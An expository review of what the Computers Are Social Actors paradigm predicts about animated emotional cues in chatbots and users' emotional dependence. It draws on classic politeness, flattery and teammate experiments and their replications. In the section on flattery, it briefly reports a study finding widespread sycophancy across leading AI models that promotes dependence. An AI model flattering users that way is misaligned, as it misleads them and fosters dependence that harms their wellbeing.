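# What the Computers Are Social Actors Paradigm Predicts about Animated Emotional Cues and Emotional Dependence on Chatbots

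## The question and the concepts it depends on

The Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) paradigm is a research programme in communication studies and human-computer interaction. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began it in the early 1990s. They held that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers that show social cues, even when they know the computer is only a machine. Chatbots, programs that converse in everyday language, show many such cues, and some now have animated interfaces that display joy, sadness or concern. It is an open question whether the animation makes people more emotionally dependent on the chatbot or mainly helps them understand what a message conveys.

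Suppose two chatbots each lose a letter that a user spent the evening on, and both send the same one-line apology. One apology appears in an ordinary, still message balloon, and the other in a balloon that heaves as if sobbing while drops fall from it. *AniBalloons* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents thirty animated balloons for six emotional states, and one of its five designs for sadness combines a sobbing motion with teardrops.

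In the first minute, the crying balloon might make the apology seem more sincere, make the chatbot seem more like a person, or quickly show the user that the news is bad. It might also seem silly. After a month, the user may have stopped noticing the tears, as people stop noticing most decoration, or may have come to look for them and to feel uneasy on days when the chatbot is unavailable. Of these effects, only the unease has much to do with dependence, and it could not be measured in the first minute.

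CASA is relevant here because it concerns how little a machine needs to draw a social response. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a Stanford seminar, Nass (1992) described experiments in which experienced computer users judged machines by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reported that minimal cues were enough to produce the effect. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of such studies and concluded that people apply the rules mindlessly, that is, out of habit and without asking whether a computer warrants them. The media equation, which Byron Reeves and Nass put forward in their 1996 book of that name, is the broader claim that people respond to media, including television and pictures, much as they respond to real people and places. *The Media Equation*, Griffin's textbook chapter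 on the book, describes their method for testing it. A researcher takes an established finding about people, such as that they like praise from others even when it is undeserved, replaces the person giving the praise with a computer, and runs the experiment again.

Reeves and Nass said that users respond socially to computers while thinking it unreasonable to do so, not that users believe computers are alive. Anthropomorphism, in the strict sense, means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A user can thank a chatbot without doing this. Nass used the word more loosely in 1992, for the social behaviour itself.

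A social cue is a feature of a machine, such as language, a name, a face or a voice, that people associate with other people. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, distinguish a cue from the meaning a perceiver gives it. For example, the drops falling from the balloon are a cue, and "it feels sorry" is the user's interpretation. Cues may produce social presence, the sense of being with another social being during an interaction. An animated emotional cue is movement in a chat interface that displays an emotion.

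### Four kinds of animated cue

The crying balloon belongs to the most abstract kind, in which the balloon or the text itself moves. An and colleagues studied 230 examples of animators' work to learn how motion alone suggests a feeling. Trembling, for example, often stood for fear, and repeated jumping for joy. They left facial features out of their balloons so that people could use the balloons alongside emoji, and kept each cycle of movement under four seconds so that it would not demand prolonged attention. Other designers have animated lettering, in one case to convey tone of voice to television viewers with impaired hearing.

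Animated emoji start from a small face that already displays the emotion, and the movement adds force or nuance. An earlier system, VibEmoji, offered users a library of motions for this purpose. An emoji that shakes with laughter therefore combines two cues, the face and the movement, and comparing it with plain text could not show which one caused an effect.

The difficulty grows with animated faces and avatars. Public Citizen (2026), an American campaign group, reports that avatars with animated, interactive faces and bodies are becoming more common among companion products. Such an avatar may have a human shape, a gaze and a voice as well as expressions. Lombard and Xu class a face as a primary cue, which can evoke a social response on its own. They class motion as a secondary cue, which has strong effects only when it seems to reveal a purpose, a mental state or adherence to a social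 ritual. If they are right, a smiling avatar and a drooping balloon are very different stimuli, and designers can learn little about the balloon from findings about the avatar.

Typing dots, progress rings and pulsing "thinking" icons are also animated, but they are status signals and display no emotion. Typing dots come from messaging between people, where they mean that somebody is composing a reply. In a chatbot, status signals correspond to something the system is doing, such as preparing a reply or running a search, so a user who takes them at face value learns something true about it. A weeping balloon displays a feeling that a designer or a piece of software has attached to the message. Nobody has shown that the system has any such feeling, so a user who takes the tears at face value may be misled.

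Designers and users both blur the line between a status and a feeling. An and colleagues describe an earlier voice assistant whose designers animated "idle", which is a status, in the same set as "bored" and "curious", which sound like feelings. Two of the 40 people who judged An and colleagues' own "Breathing" balloon, which swells slowly to convey calmness, thought it looked like "thinking". Displays of concern are also ambiguous. If the balloon droops when a user reports a bereavement, the user may see the chatbot's own sadness, an acknowledgement of theirs, or a sign that the conversation has turned serious. Researchers therefore can't conclude much from a designer's label for a cue until someone has asked users how they read it.

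### Dependence, attachment, reliance and heavy use

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling that one needs it and being distressed when separated from it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with ChatGPT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking participants to rate five statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). One reads "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness", and another is that the user could not bear to lose access. Two more are that the user always needs the chatbot to be available and that the user needs it more than other people need theirs. The last is that the user thinks they are emotionally dependent. The researchers took the baseline at the end of the first week rather than before the trial because they wanted it to reflect some use of the chatbot.

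The statements come from research on human couples. Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) validated a nine-item Affective Dependence Scale with two parts. Submission covers accommodating and giving way to the other person, and Craving covers an imperative need for that person. Fang and colleagues used the Craving part and replaced the person with the chatbot. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, uses a similar adaptation and further rewords items that still sounded romantic.

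The statements lose some meaning when they are applied to a chatbot instead of a partner. A partner who grows distant has done something, but respondents may take a chatbot "distancing itself" to mean that the service fails, the company changes the model, or the replies turn cool. The five statements also omit the need for constant expressions of affection, which is one of six groups of items in the 23-item questionnaire for couples that *The Impact of Insecure Attachment on Emotional Dependence on a Partner* describes. An animated display of feeling would seem to bear most directly on this part of dependence. A user could come to want the tears and smiles very much and still report little distress at the thought of losing access.

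Emotional attachment is a felt bond with the chatbot, and it may exist without distress or harm. Someone fond of a companion chatbot, meaning one that its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant, might be sorry to see the service close but be over it within days. Still, attachment and emotional dependence often occur together. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of people's exchanges with AI companions, codes them separately and records them together five times. Bonds also form with chatbots that are not companion products. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, written for Virginia's legislature, traces the risks to the underlying technology and design features, whether the product is a companion or a general-purpose assistant.

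Reliance means turning to a chatbot for help or acting on what it says, with or without a bond. Heavy use refers only to how often or how long someone uses a chatbot. People mix all of these concepts together in ordinary speech, as a survey of 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 shows. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) found that 74 of them agreed they were dependent on chatbots. Those 74 typically used one several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length did not distinguish the two groups. They mostly described reliance: asking the chatbot first, saving time, and handing over schoolwork and decisions. Some vented to it or used it to calm themselves, but only five reported using chatbots for companionship.

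The median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, both for the self-described dependent users and for everyone else. For the statement about always needing chatbots to be available, the median was 2.5 for the self-described dependent users and 1 for everyone else. Agreement with this second statement probably reflects how useful people find chatbots. A student who drafts every essay with a chatbot needs it to be available, much as a commuter needs the train. When researchers average the five statements into one score, a modest rise could therefore come from convenience, so it helps to know which answers changed.

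Behavioural addiction is a stronger claim than any of these. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which research on chatbots had not supplied. The paper objects to at least four "ChatGPT addiction" scales modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Some researchers have continued to use the addiction framework. *Frictionless Love* (2026) applies a six-sign model of addiction to Reddit posts about AI companions, including signs such as the chatbot becoming the most important thing in a person's life and harm to relationships or work. Addiction in this sense does not require an emotional bond. One of the patterns in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026)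 is compulsive question-asking, in which people keep seeking answers until they neglect their responsibilities.

Measures of dependence and problematic use can overlap even when the two are defined separately. Fang and colleagues measured problematic use with its own set of eleven statements. These include failed attempts to cut down and lost sleep, but also anxiety or irritability when the chatbot is unavailable, which is hard to distinguish from the distress in their dependence measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies by Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), reports that this confusion is widespread in the field. A headline finding about "AI dependence" may therefore concern a bond, a habit or the use of a chatbot for homework help, and the wording of the questions is the best guide to which.

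### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that animated emotional cues deepen emotional dependence. To test it, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot for several weeks, with the same words and the same voice, if any, and show the cues to only one group. If the hypothesis is true, that group should end up feeling a greater need for the chatbot and more distress at losing it. Liking the chatbot more or talking to it for longer would not be enough to show dependence, although either might be a step toward it.

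The rival suggestion is that the cues aid comprehension. Users who see the cue should grasp a message's emotional tone, such as the sincerity of an apology or the seriousness of a warning, faster or more accurately than users who read the same words in a still balloon. Comprehension here means understanding the message, not the chatbot. Someone who concludes from the weeping balloon that the software is grieving has read the display as its designer intended, but may have completely misunderstood the chatbot.

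The two hypotheses concern different outcomes, comprehension and dependence, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other, although people tend to present them as alternatives. An experimenter can test comprehension in a few minutes, while dependence takes weeks to develop and becomes apparent only when users are separated from the chatbot or imagine being separated from it. Both hypotheses could be true for connected reasons, since users may come to miss the same display that they instantly recognise as sorrow on their behalf. Both could also be false if the words convey the apology well enough by themselves and users no longer notice the tears by the second week.

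## What the theory predicts, and what it leaves out

The founding experiments of CASA dealt with politeness, flattery, teamwork and gender stereotypes, but not dependence, and a text-only computer that praises its own teaching has little in common with an animated balloon that weeps. The theory doesn't specify how many social cues are enough or what happens after the first session, so any prediction about the balloon has to be derived and depends on how one fills those two gaps.

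### Scripts and mindlessness

CASA rests on the idea of a social script, a remembered sequence of behaviour for a familiar kind of situation. For example, someone who bumps into a stranger says sorry and the stranger says it's fine, without either having to work out what to do.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, quote Nass and Moon's account of what makes social responses to computers mindless. People attend to cues that fit a script meant for other people, apply that script to a machine, and overlook signs that the machine is not a social being. "Mindless" here refers to this selective attention, not to a lack of intelligence or alertness. For example, when a chatbot apologises for losing her letter, a user may type "no problem" before she considers that it is not a person.

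Reeves and Nass explained this readiness by evolution. For almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people never had to tell real social partners from simulated ones. People can reason themselves out of the response, as frightened cinema-goers do by repeating that it's only a film, but this takes effort, and they rarely manage it when they are tired or busy. But the experiments don't show where the response came from. A habit learned from years of talking to other people would produce the same results, and Lombard and Xu allow for both origins. The difference matters for chatbots because people can learn new habits for machines much faster than brains evolve.

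CASA's founders also rejected simpler explanations. Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism, meaning a sincere belief that computers are human-like, could not explain their results. Reeves and Nass considered whether users were being polite to the programmer. In their politeness experiment, some participants rated a computer on that same computer, and others rated it on a second machine across the room. The second group assumed that one programmer was responsible for both machines, yet gave less flattering ratings than the first. Concern for the programmer's feelings should have made both groups equally polite. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, later tested the same explanation by telling some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers.

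CASA is hard to connect to research on dependence because, under the theory, people respond socially to computers without noticing. Participants in the politeness experiment confidently denied that they would change an evaluation to be polite to a computer, and Reeves and Nass concluded that asking people about their social responses is a poor way to detect them. Fang and colleagues, however, measured dependence with a scale that consists entirely of questions about how people feel. A person who agrees that she could not bear to lose the chatbot has noticed a feeling and admitted to it, which differs from the unnoticed reflex that CASA describes. The reflex may develop into the feeling, but the theory does not explain how.

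### How many cues are enough

Gambino and colleagues draw two conditions from the early texts. A machine must show enough cues for a person to "categorize it as worthy of social responses", in Nass and Moon's words, and the person must see the machine as the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. A chatbot easily meets these conditions, but a stapler with googly eyes does not, because it does not seem capable of starting a conversation. However, nobody has defined "enough", and Nass and Moon conceded, in a passage that Lombard and Xu quote, that CASA "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur".

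On the threshold reading of the theory, cues matter only until a person begins to treat the machine as a social actor. Reeves and Nass leaned this way. When they gave their computer a human voice, the interaction was no more social than with plain text, and they concluded that people "don't need much of a cue to respond socially". A chatbot that can hold a conversation has already triggered the social response through its language and its ability to answer what the user has just typed, so tears on the balloon should add little.

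On the graded reading, more or stronger cues produce a stronger response, so the tears should strengthen it. Nass came close to this view. Lombard and Xu note that by 2004 he counted displays of emotion, along with language, voice and a face, among the cues that may lead people to apply etiquette to computers. He also thought that machines with more of these cues would probably draw broader and more robust responses.

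Lombard and Xu make the graded reading explicit in their extension of CASA, the Media Are Social Actors paradigm. They propose that, other things being equal, people respond more socially to a technology with more cues or more humanlike cues, and that the quality of the cues matters more than their number. By their ranking of cues, a drooping balloon should increase social responses less than an animated face would. They also expect rich, humanlike cues to produce unreflective responses, while a strong response to sparse cues is more likely to be deliberate, as when drivers name their cars. A user who feels sorry for a balloon may therefore be partly playing along. Lombard and Xu don't predict the size of any of these effects, so even a very small effect of the tears would be consistent with their propositions.

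An experimenter could test the threshold reading against the graded one by adding the same animation to a fluent chatbot and to a bare program that prints results without addressing anyone. On the threshold reading, the animation might be enough to trigger a social response to the bare program but should not change the response to the chatbot. On the graded reading, it should strengthen the response to both. Testing only the chatbot would be less informative, because finding no effect could mean either that the threshold reading is right or that the cue is weak and the experiment too small.

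Each reading may also hold for only some responses. Lombard and Xu cite a 2010 experiment by Lee in which cartoon characters made a computer more socially attractive and more trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective. An animated balloon could likewise make people warm to a chatbot without changing how politely they treat it, and warmth matters more than politeness for dependence.

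In the original politeness study, both groups worked with the same computer showing the same cues, but the groups differed in whether that computer or another one asked for the evaluation. Counting cues misses this difference in social situation. Cues may determine whether a user treats a chatbot as a social actor at all, while the chatbot's behaviour determines which social script the user follows. Even on the threshold reading, then, tears could matter by turning an exchange about a lost file into an exchange with someone who is upset, where the script is to console. They would do this mainly when the chatbot's words are ambiguous. A drooping balloon might make "The letter is gone" read as a confession rather than a neutral report, but "I'm so sorry, I've lost your letter" is already clear without it.

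### What experience changes

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that CASA experiments typically involved a single interaction with a computer that followed fixed rules. Reeves and Nass insisted that the social responses they saw were more than passing impulses, and their evidence was that politeness lasted through a whole tutoring session. That supports their claim, but one session is much too short to show how people respond to a computer over the course of a relationship.

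Gambino and colleagues argue that people have since had decades of practice with machines and have developed scripts specific to them, which they apply as mindlessly as the scripts they use with people. For example, someone might interrupt a voice assistant mid-sentence without thinking about it, though doing so to a person would be rude. The long-term studies they cite have mixed results. In one, users of a smartphone agent developed trust and a sense of partnership over two months, having had neither at the start. In another, children's social responses to robots declined as the robots failed to meet the children's expectations.

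A script of this kind could either weaken or strengthen the effect of the balloon's tears. Someone who has exchanged animated stickers for ten years may have learned that movement and tears in chat windows are just decoration. A regular user of companion chatbots may have learned to ask what is wrong when the character looks sad, and to expect a tender reply.

This flexibility makes the extension somewhat less useful as a theory. If users respond to the tears as they would to a friend's, the original CASA explains it, and if they ignore the tears, a script for machines explains that. Neither result could count against the extended theory unless researchers had established beforehand which script a group of users was likely to follow. Gambino and colleagues do say that identifying the scripts is the first task. Lombard and Xu's version has a similar weakness. They argue that a study in which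 people fail to treat machines as humans would not refute it, since people also treat children, strangers and friends differently.

Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, regard CASA's basic assumption as valid, although they note possible limits for desktop computers, the machines on which Nass and his colleagues established it. If familiarity has weakened the response to desktop computers, it may in time weaken the response to chatbots too.

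Minor cues may be especially likely to lose their effect. Lombard and Xu describe a study in which people let a short robot come closer than a tall one in single trials, but the difference faded over three weeks of repeated trials. If the effect of tears on a balloon fades in the same way, a twenty-minute experiment will overstate their effect on someone who sees them every day.

### The steps from a cue to dependence

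For animation to cause dependence by the most obvious route, the user has to, in order, notice the movement, attribute an emotion to the chatbot, like it more or feel closer to it, use it more, and come to need it. CASA and the media equation cover this sequence only up to about the third step, where the user likes the chatbot more or feels closer to it.

Reeves and Nass explain why users notice animated emotional cues. Motion draws attention in the physical world, and they found that motion on a screen, especially toward the viewer, stimulates the brain as if the moving objects were present. They treated this as a natural rule rather than a social one, so it should apply as much to a spinning progress ring as to an emotional cue.

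CASA helps less than one might expect in explaining how people attribute emotion. Reeves and Nass describe an interface project in which a bug made a character vanish from the screen. Users felt that it had left because it was angry, although it had displayed no anger. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, illustrate how loosely people's inferences about a robot can be tied to its design. When a robot backs away from an approaching person, the person may conclude that it is frightened or that it is politely making way. Phillips and de Visser expect such inferences to change over repeated encounters, with novelty encouraging rich ones and familiarity perhaps restraining them. Designers cannot use CASA to predict which emotion a user will infer, and according to Nass and Moon the user need not sincerely infer any.

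The theory predicts liking more readily than closeness. CASA researchers found that people like computers that flatter them, which suggests they would also like a chatbot that appears to care. But in a laboratory experiment by Schechtman, participants held a text conversation with a scripted program, and those who believed that a person in the next room was replying showed many more of the behaviours that establish a relationship than those who did not. People may respond socially to a machine without coming close to forming a relationship with it.

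CASA does not imply that users will then come back more often, and its single-session experiments could not show whether anyone would return the next day. Theories of habit formation address why people return. When someone repeats an action in the same circumstances, such as opening an app in bed, those circumstances begin to prompt it, even if the action has become less rewarding. Fabes and colleagues list routine formation among the ways in which time shapes a person's relationship with a chatbot. Such a routine could form just as well around a still balloon, and it could keep someone using the chatbot heavily without any bond.

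Researchers have used attachment theory, first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, to explain how dependence forms. An attachment figure is someone whom a person seeks out when distressed and whose absence is itself distressing. Fabes and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Xie and Pentina applied the theory to users of Replika, a companion chatbot. People who were distressed and isolated could form attachment bonds with the chatbot when it gave them emotional support and a sense of security. *From Reliance to Overreliance* similarly reports that dependency often appeared as users turned to their companions more and more for support, reassurance or help with personal difficulties. On this account, users become dependent because the chatbot reliably makes them feel better. An animated cue such as a drooping balloon would contribute only to the extent that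 it made the comfort more convincing.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, names in its title three things a chatbot can bring to a relationship without having feelings. Animated emotion might help a chatbot seem like a recognisable individual, but it cannot create a shared past, which depends on the chatbot's memory and on how long the teenager has been talking to it.

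In their one observation about separation, Reeves and Nass suggested that users find it hard to replace an on-screen character because they don't want to make it feel bad. A polite person might hesitate to dismiss a waiter for the same reason. This concern for the character's feelings differs from dependence, in which a user dreads losing the chatbot for her own sake.

### Social need as a starting point

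This sequence begins with something a designer did. The original CASA paradigm included little about users, and one complaint about it in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) is that it ignores differences in their personalities. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, begin with the user instead. They propose that people attribute human qualities to a thing more readily when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict how it will behave, and when they lack social connection with other people.

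An animated emotional cue works mainly through the first of these influences. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, which applies the theory to on-screen characters, explains that humanlike expression makes knowledge about humans more accessible. Another influence, a lack of connection, does not depend on the design, so a lonely user may find sympathy even in a balloon that doesn't move.

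Research on mobile phones extends this reasoning to problematic use. *The relationship between loneliness and mobile phone addiction among Chinese college students* and *College students' loneliness and mobile phone addiction* both propose that students whose social needs go unmet come to see their phones as humanlike, and that this links loneliness to addiction. If unmet needs can make a phone seem humanlike even though it has no face of its own and sheds no tears, animation is not necessary for the later steps toward dependence, although it might still speed them up.

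Survey data can be misleading here because lonely people may both attribute more emotion to a chatbot and become more dependent on it. A survey would then show that users who see more feeling in the chatbot are more dependent, even if the animation affected neither. Randomly assigning people to animated and still versions avoids this problem by spreading lonely people evenly across the two groups.

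Epley and colleagues' theory does not settle whether animation would affect lonely people more than others. Lonely people might take the tears as a sign that somebody cares, or they might already have imagined as much feeling as the tears could suggest. If people attribute feelings to a chatbot partly because they want to understand and predict behaviour they find unpredictable, an animation that made the behaviour easier to follow could remove that reason, even though its humanlike expression would also encourage them to attribute feelings to the chatbot.

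### A worked example with invented numbers

A small cue has to pass through every link to reach dependence, and it loses strength at each one. Suppose that adding the animation raises the emotion that users attribute to the chatbot by 0.5 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose also that a rise of one standard deviation in attributed emotion raises closeness by 0.5, that the same rise in closeness raises use by 0.3, and that the same rise in use raises dependence by 0.3. All four numbers are invented. The effect on dependence is their product:

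0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0225 standard deviations

If scores on a five-point dependence scale had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (also an invented figure), the average would rise by less than 0.02 of a point. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need only about 64 in each to detect the half-standard-deviation rise in attributed emotion. With numbers like these, an ordinary laboratory study could show convincingly that users attribute emotion to the balloon and still have almost no chance of finding an effect on dependence.

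The multiplication assumes that each link is causal and linear, so that a small change passes through at the same rate as a large one. It also assumes that the animation affects dependence only through this chain and that no later step affects an earlier one.

Assuming a linear effect may hide large effects on a few users. If only one user in fifty reacted, the same average of 0.0225 would mean a rise of more than one standard deviation for that user. A designer could truthfully report a negligible average effect while a small group came to some harm.

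Someone can grow dependent on a chatbot without spending more time with it, because the time comes to mean more. If closeness also raised dependence directly, at an invented rate of 0.3, this path would add 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the total would be 0.0975, more than four times the original figure.

Chatbot use and closeness may also reinforce each other. Fabes and colleagues cite a survey in which people who used chatbots more often also reported stronger attachment, but the survey cannot show which led to which, and both directions may operate. They also stress that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so it is noticeably different by the five hundredth exchange from what it was at the tenth. Suppose that a rise of one standard deviation in use increases closeness by 0.3 standard deviations. Each trip around the loop, from closeness to use and back, then adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09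 of the previous gain. If these additions die away, the effect on dependence settles at 0.0225 ÷ (1 − 0.09), or about 0.0247, barely above the 0.0225 expected without feedback.

If closeness instead accumulates without fading, and each week's extra use adds to it at the same rate, the gain in closeness grows by 9 per cent a week. After twelve weeks, the effect on dependence is about 2.8 times as large, at 0.063. Growth like this could not continue indefinitely, and the effect would be smaller if users got used to the tears. If the animation's effect on attributed emotion halved before any closeness had built up, its later effects on closeness and dependence would halve too.

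Because a bond builds up over time, it could also outlast the cue that helped start it. By the time a user stopped noticing the animated tears, she might have had months of conversations with the chatbot and formed a habit of turning to it at night. An experimenter could test this by switching off the animation partway through a long trial. If dependence in that group then fell to the level of users who had never seen the tears, it had depended on the animation. If it stayed higher, something else was sustaining it.

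## Experiments on social responses to computers with few cues

The experiments behind CASA used computers with no face, no name and often no voice. How much we can infer from the results about an animated cue such as a crying balloon depends on what the experimenters measured and whether later researchers could reproduce their findings.

### Politeness to a computer

Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrated the politeness rule with their own book. If one of them phoned a reader to ask how she liked it, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be less kind if someone else asked. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) replaced the two callers with computers. They ran the experiment once with text and once with a voice, using 30 participants each time.

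An experimenter told each participant that a computer would tutor her, test her and score her answers. The computer then showed her twenty facts about American culture, such as "Forty-three percent of American teenagers kiss on the first date", and she indicated how much she already knew about each. Everyone saw the same twenty facts, but the experimenters told each participant that the computer was choosing them from a stock of a thousand to suit her knowledge. They told this story to make the session feel like an interaction.

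Participants then answered twelve multiple-choice questions, including one about the percentage of Americans who marry their high-school prom date. The computer told every participant that she had answered the same eight questions correctly. It also praised its own teaching, with comments such as "this computer performed extremely well", which made it clear that a favorable evaluation would be the polite answer.

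Finally, participants gave 21 ratings of the tutoring and the scoring, for qualities such as helpfulness, friendliness and fairness. A third of them did this on the computer that had taught them, a third on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper. The evidence for politeness is the difference between the groups' ratings, because a high rating alone might mean only that the participant liked the tutor.

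Apart from its use of language, the text version had almost nothing human about it. It called itself "this computer" rather than "I", and it used no pictures, sounds or words that suggested feelings. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the original results. The ten people who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it 5.6 on average, and the ten who answered on the other computer rated the teaching computer 4.5. The first group's answers also varied less, which the experimenters took as a sign of white lies, reasoning that honest opinions differ more than polite ones.

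The difference in ratings is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a social psychology experiment. But with ten people in each group, a difference had to reach nearly one standard deviation to be statistically significant. In an experiment this small, a modest effect will usually not reach significance, and when it does, the estimate of its size will be much too large.

### Voices, flattery and teammates

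In 1997, Nass, Moon and Nancy Green tested whether people apply gender stereotypes to computers. Their 40 participants used computers whose voices were the only hint of gender. They found all three stereotypes they looked for. For example, participants rated computers with female voices as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and computers with male voices as more knowledgeable about technology (Jones and Zellou, 2024, *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*). The experimenters had not deceived participants about where the voices came from, so participants had no reason to imagine a person at the other end.

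Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance. They still reported better moods than the neutral group, thought they had performed better, and regarded the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of the sincere praise group.

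The flattery result bears more closely on animated emotion than the other classic results do, because it suggests that people can enjoy a display they know is empty. A user might likewise warm to a crying balloon while knowing the tears are only decoration. The comparison is loose, however, because flattery tells the user something pleasant about herself, while the tears are about the chatbot. Flattery also needs only words. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that excessive agreement and flattery were widespread across 11 leading AI models.

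In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank twelve items, including a flashlight, a mirror and two quarts of vodka, by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged comments with a computer. The program created the computer's ranking by rearranging the student's, so that the two rankings differed to the same degree for every student. The experimenters told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. They also told half of each group that they were on a "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the rest that they were individuals working with a "green computer".

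Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like its teammates and found its information friendlier and of higher quality. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's than the other students did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The team name and colour had no detectable effect on these measures. The computer presented the same information to everyone, so the difference came from the students' belief that they shared an evaluation with it.

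A drooping balloon is more like the blue label than the shared evaluation, because it changes how the chatbot looks without changing what the user stands to gain or lose. The analogy is weak, though, because a comparison of 28 people with 28 others can't rule out an effect of half a standard deviation, and a colour does not display an emotion. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, also suspected that the label had failed because there was no rival team.

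### Attempts to repeat the results

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 young adults at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants answered on the computer that had taught them or on the other one, and the answers varied by about the same amount in both groups. With this many participants, the result is hard to reconcile with a politeness effect of more than about 0.3 standard deviations, a fifth of the original estimate.

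Heyselaar concluded that the effect had been real but short-lived. But two measurements thirty years apart can show a decline only if the first was accurate, and the first came from twenty people. The original study may have exaggerated a small effect or found one by chance. The participants also came from different countries as well as different generations, and facts about prom dates probably mean less to students in the Netherlands than to students at Stanford.

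It is also possible that the participants were polite to both computers. Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume that devices share data through the cloud, so a participant may have thought that the first computer would see what she typed into the second. The averages fit this explanation, because both groups gave ratings close to those of the polite group in the original experiment. But they fit equally well if everyone honestly thought the tutor was decent. Asking participants what they believed the first computer could see would help to show which explanation is right.

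Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested the idea with robots in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?* FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failure because the data did not support the hypotheses. The study was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with different materials, so it is weaker evidence about the original experiment than Heyselaar's study but stronger evidence about whether the effect generalises. A robot's body also gives people more to respond to than a screen of text.

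In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people did seven tasks on a handheld organiser or a smartphone. When the device was present during the evaluation, they listed fewer things they liked about it and more that they disliked, the opposite of what they would do if they were being polite to it.

Experiments with voices have had mixed results. Jones and Zellou had 85 American students use an online "TutorBot" that taught one topic in a male voice and another in a female voice. The voice's gender made no significant difference to how much students remembered or how they rated the tutor on either topic. Students who heard a Spanish accent rated the tutor as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful, although they remembered the facts about as well as other students. They may have applied a prejudice about people to a machine, or some may have thought that an app using a synthetic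 Spanish voice to read English was badly made.

Even when people respond socially to a machine, they often respond less than they would to a person. Johnson and Gardner describe a 1998 experiment by Morkes, Kernal and Nass in which participants communicated with a partner through a computer. Participants found the partner equally likeable and funny whether they believed it was a person or a program, but those who believed it was a person showed more amusement, made more sociable comments and spent longer on the task. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human. In *One size fits all?* (2026), participants were less considerate towards robots than towards people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

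Sundar and Nass tested whether people who seem to respond to a computer are really responding to its programmer. Johnson and Gardner report that participants who thought they were dealing with a programmer behaved differently from those who thought they were dealing with a computer. The result supports the CASA claim that people respond to the machine itself, but it does not show that they respond to it as strongly as they would to another person.

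### Whether familiarity weakens the response

Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught them and praised itself would have been new to them. On this account, the students at Radboud felt no need to spare a computer's feelings because they had grown up with computers. Heyselaar suggests that people could also stop responding socially to chatbots within a generation.

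Other studies fit this pattern if one accepts Heyselaar's judgement of which technologies were new. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to robots in a 2021 study. Five years is a short time for the public to get used to robots, and Heyselaar offers no separate measure of how familiar they had become. Without one, it is too easy to judge whether a technology was new by whether the effect appeared. The experiment with handheld devices also fits the proposal poorly, because none of its participants had used a handheld organiser before and they still weren't polite to the devices.

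Experience with computers may strengthen social responses. Johnson and Gardner argue that experienced users operate computers automatically, which makes them more likely to apply social rules without thinking. They assigned 60 students to work alone, on a team of people, or on a team that included computers. Overall, the students showed no significant effects. When the researchers divided them by self-reported computer experience, effects appeared only among the 28 more experienced students.

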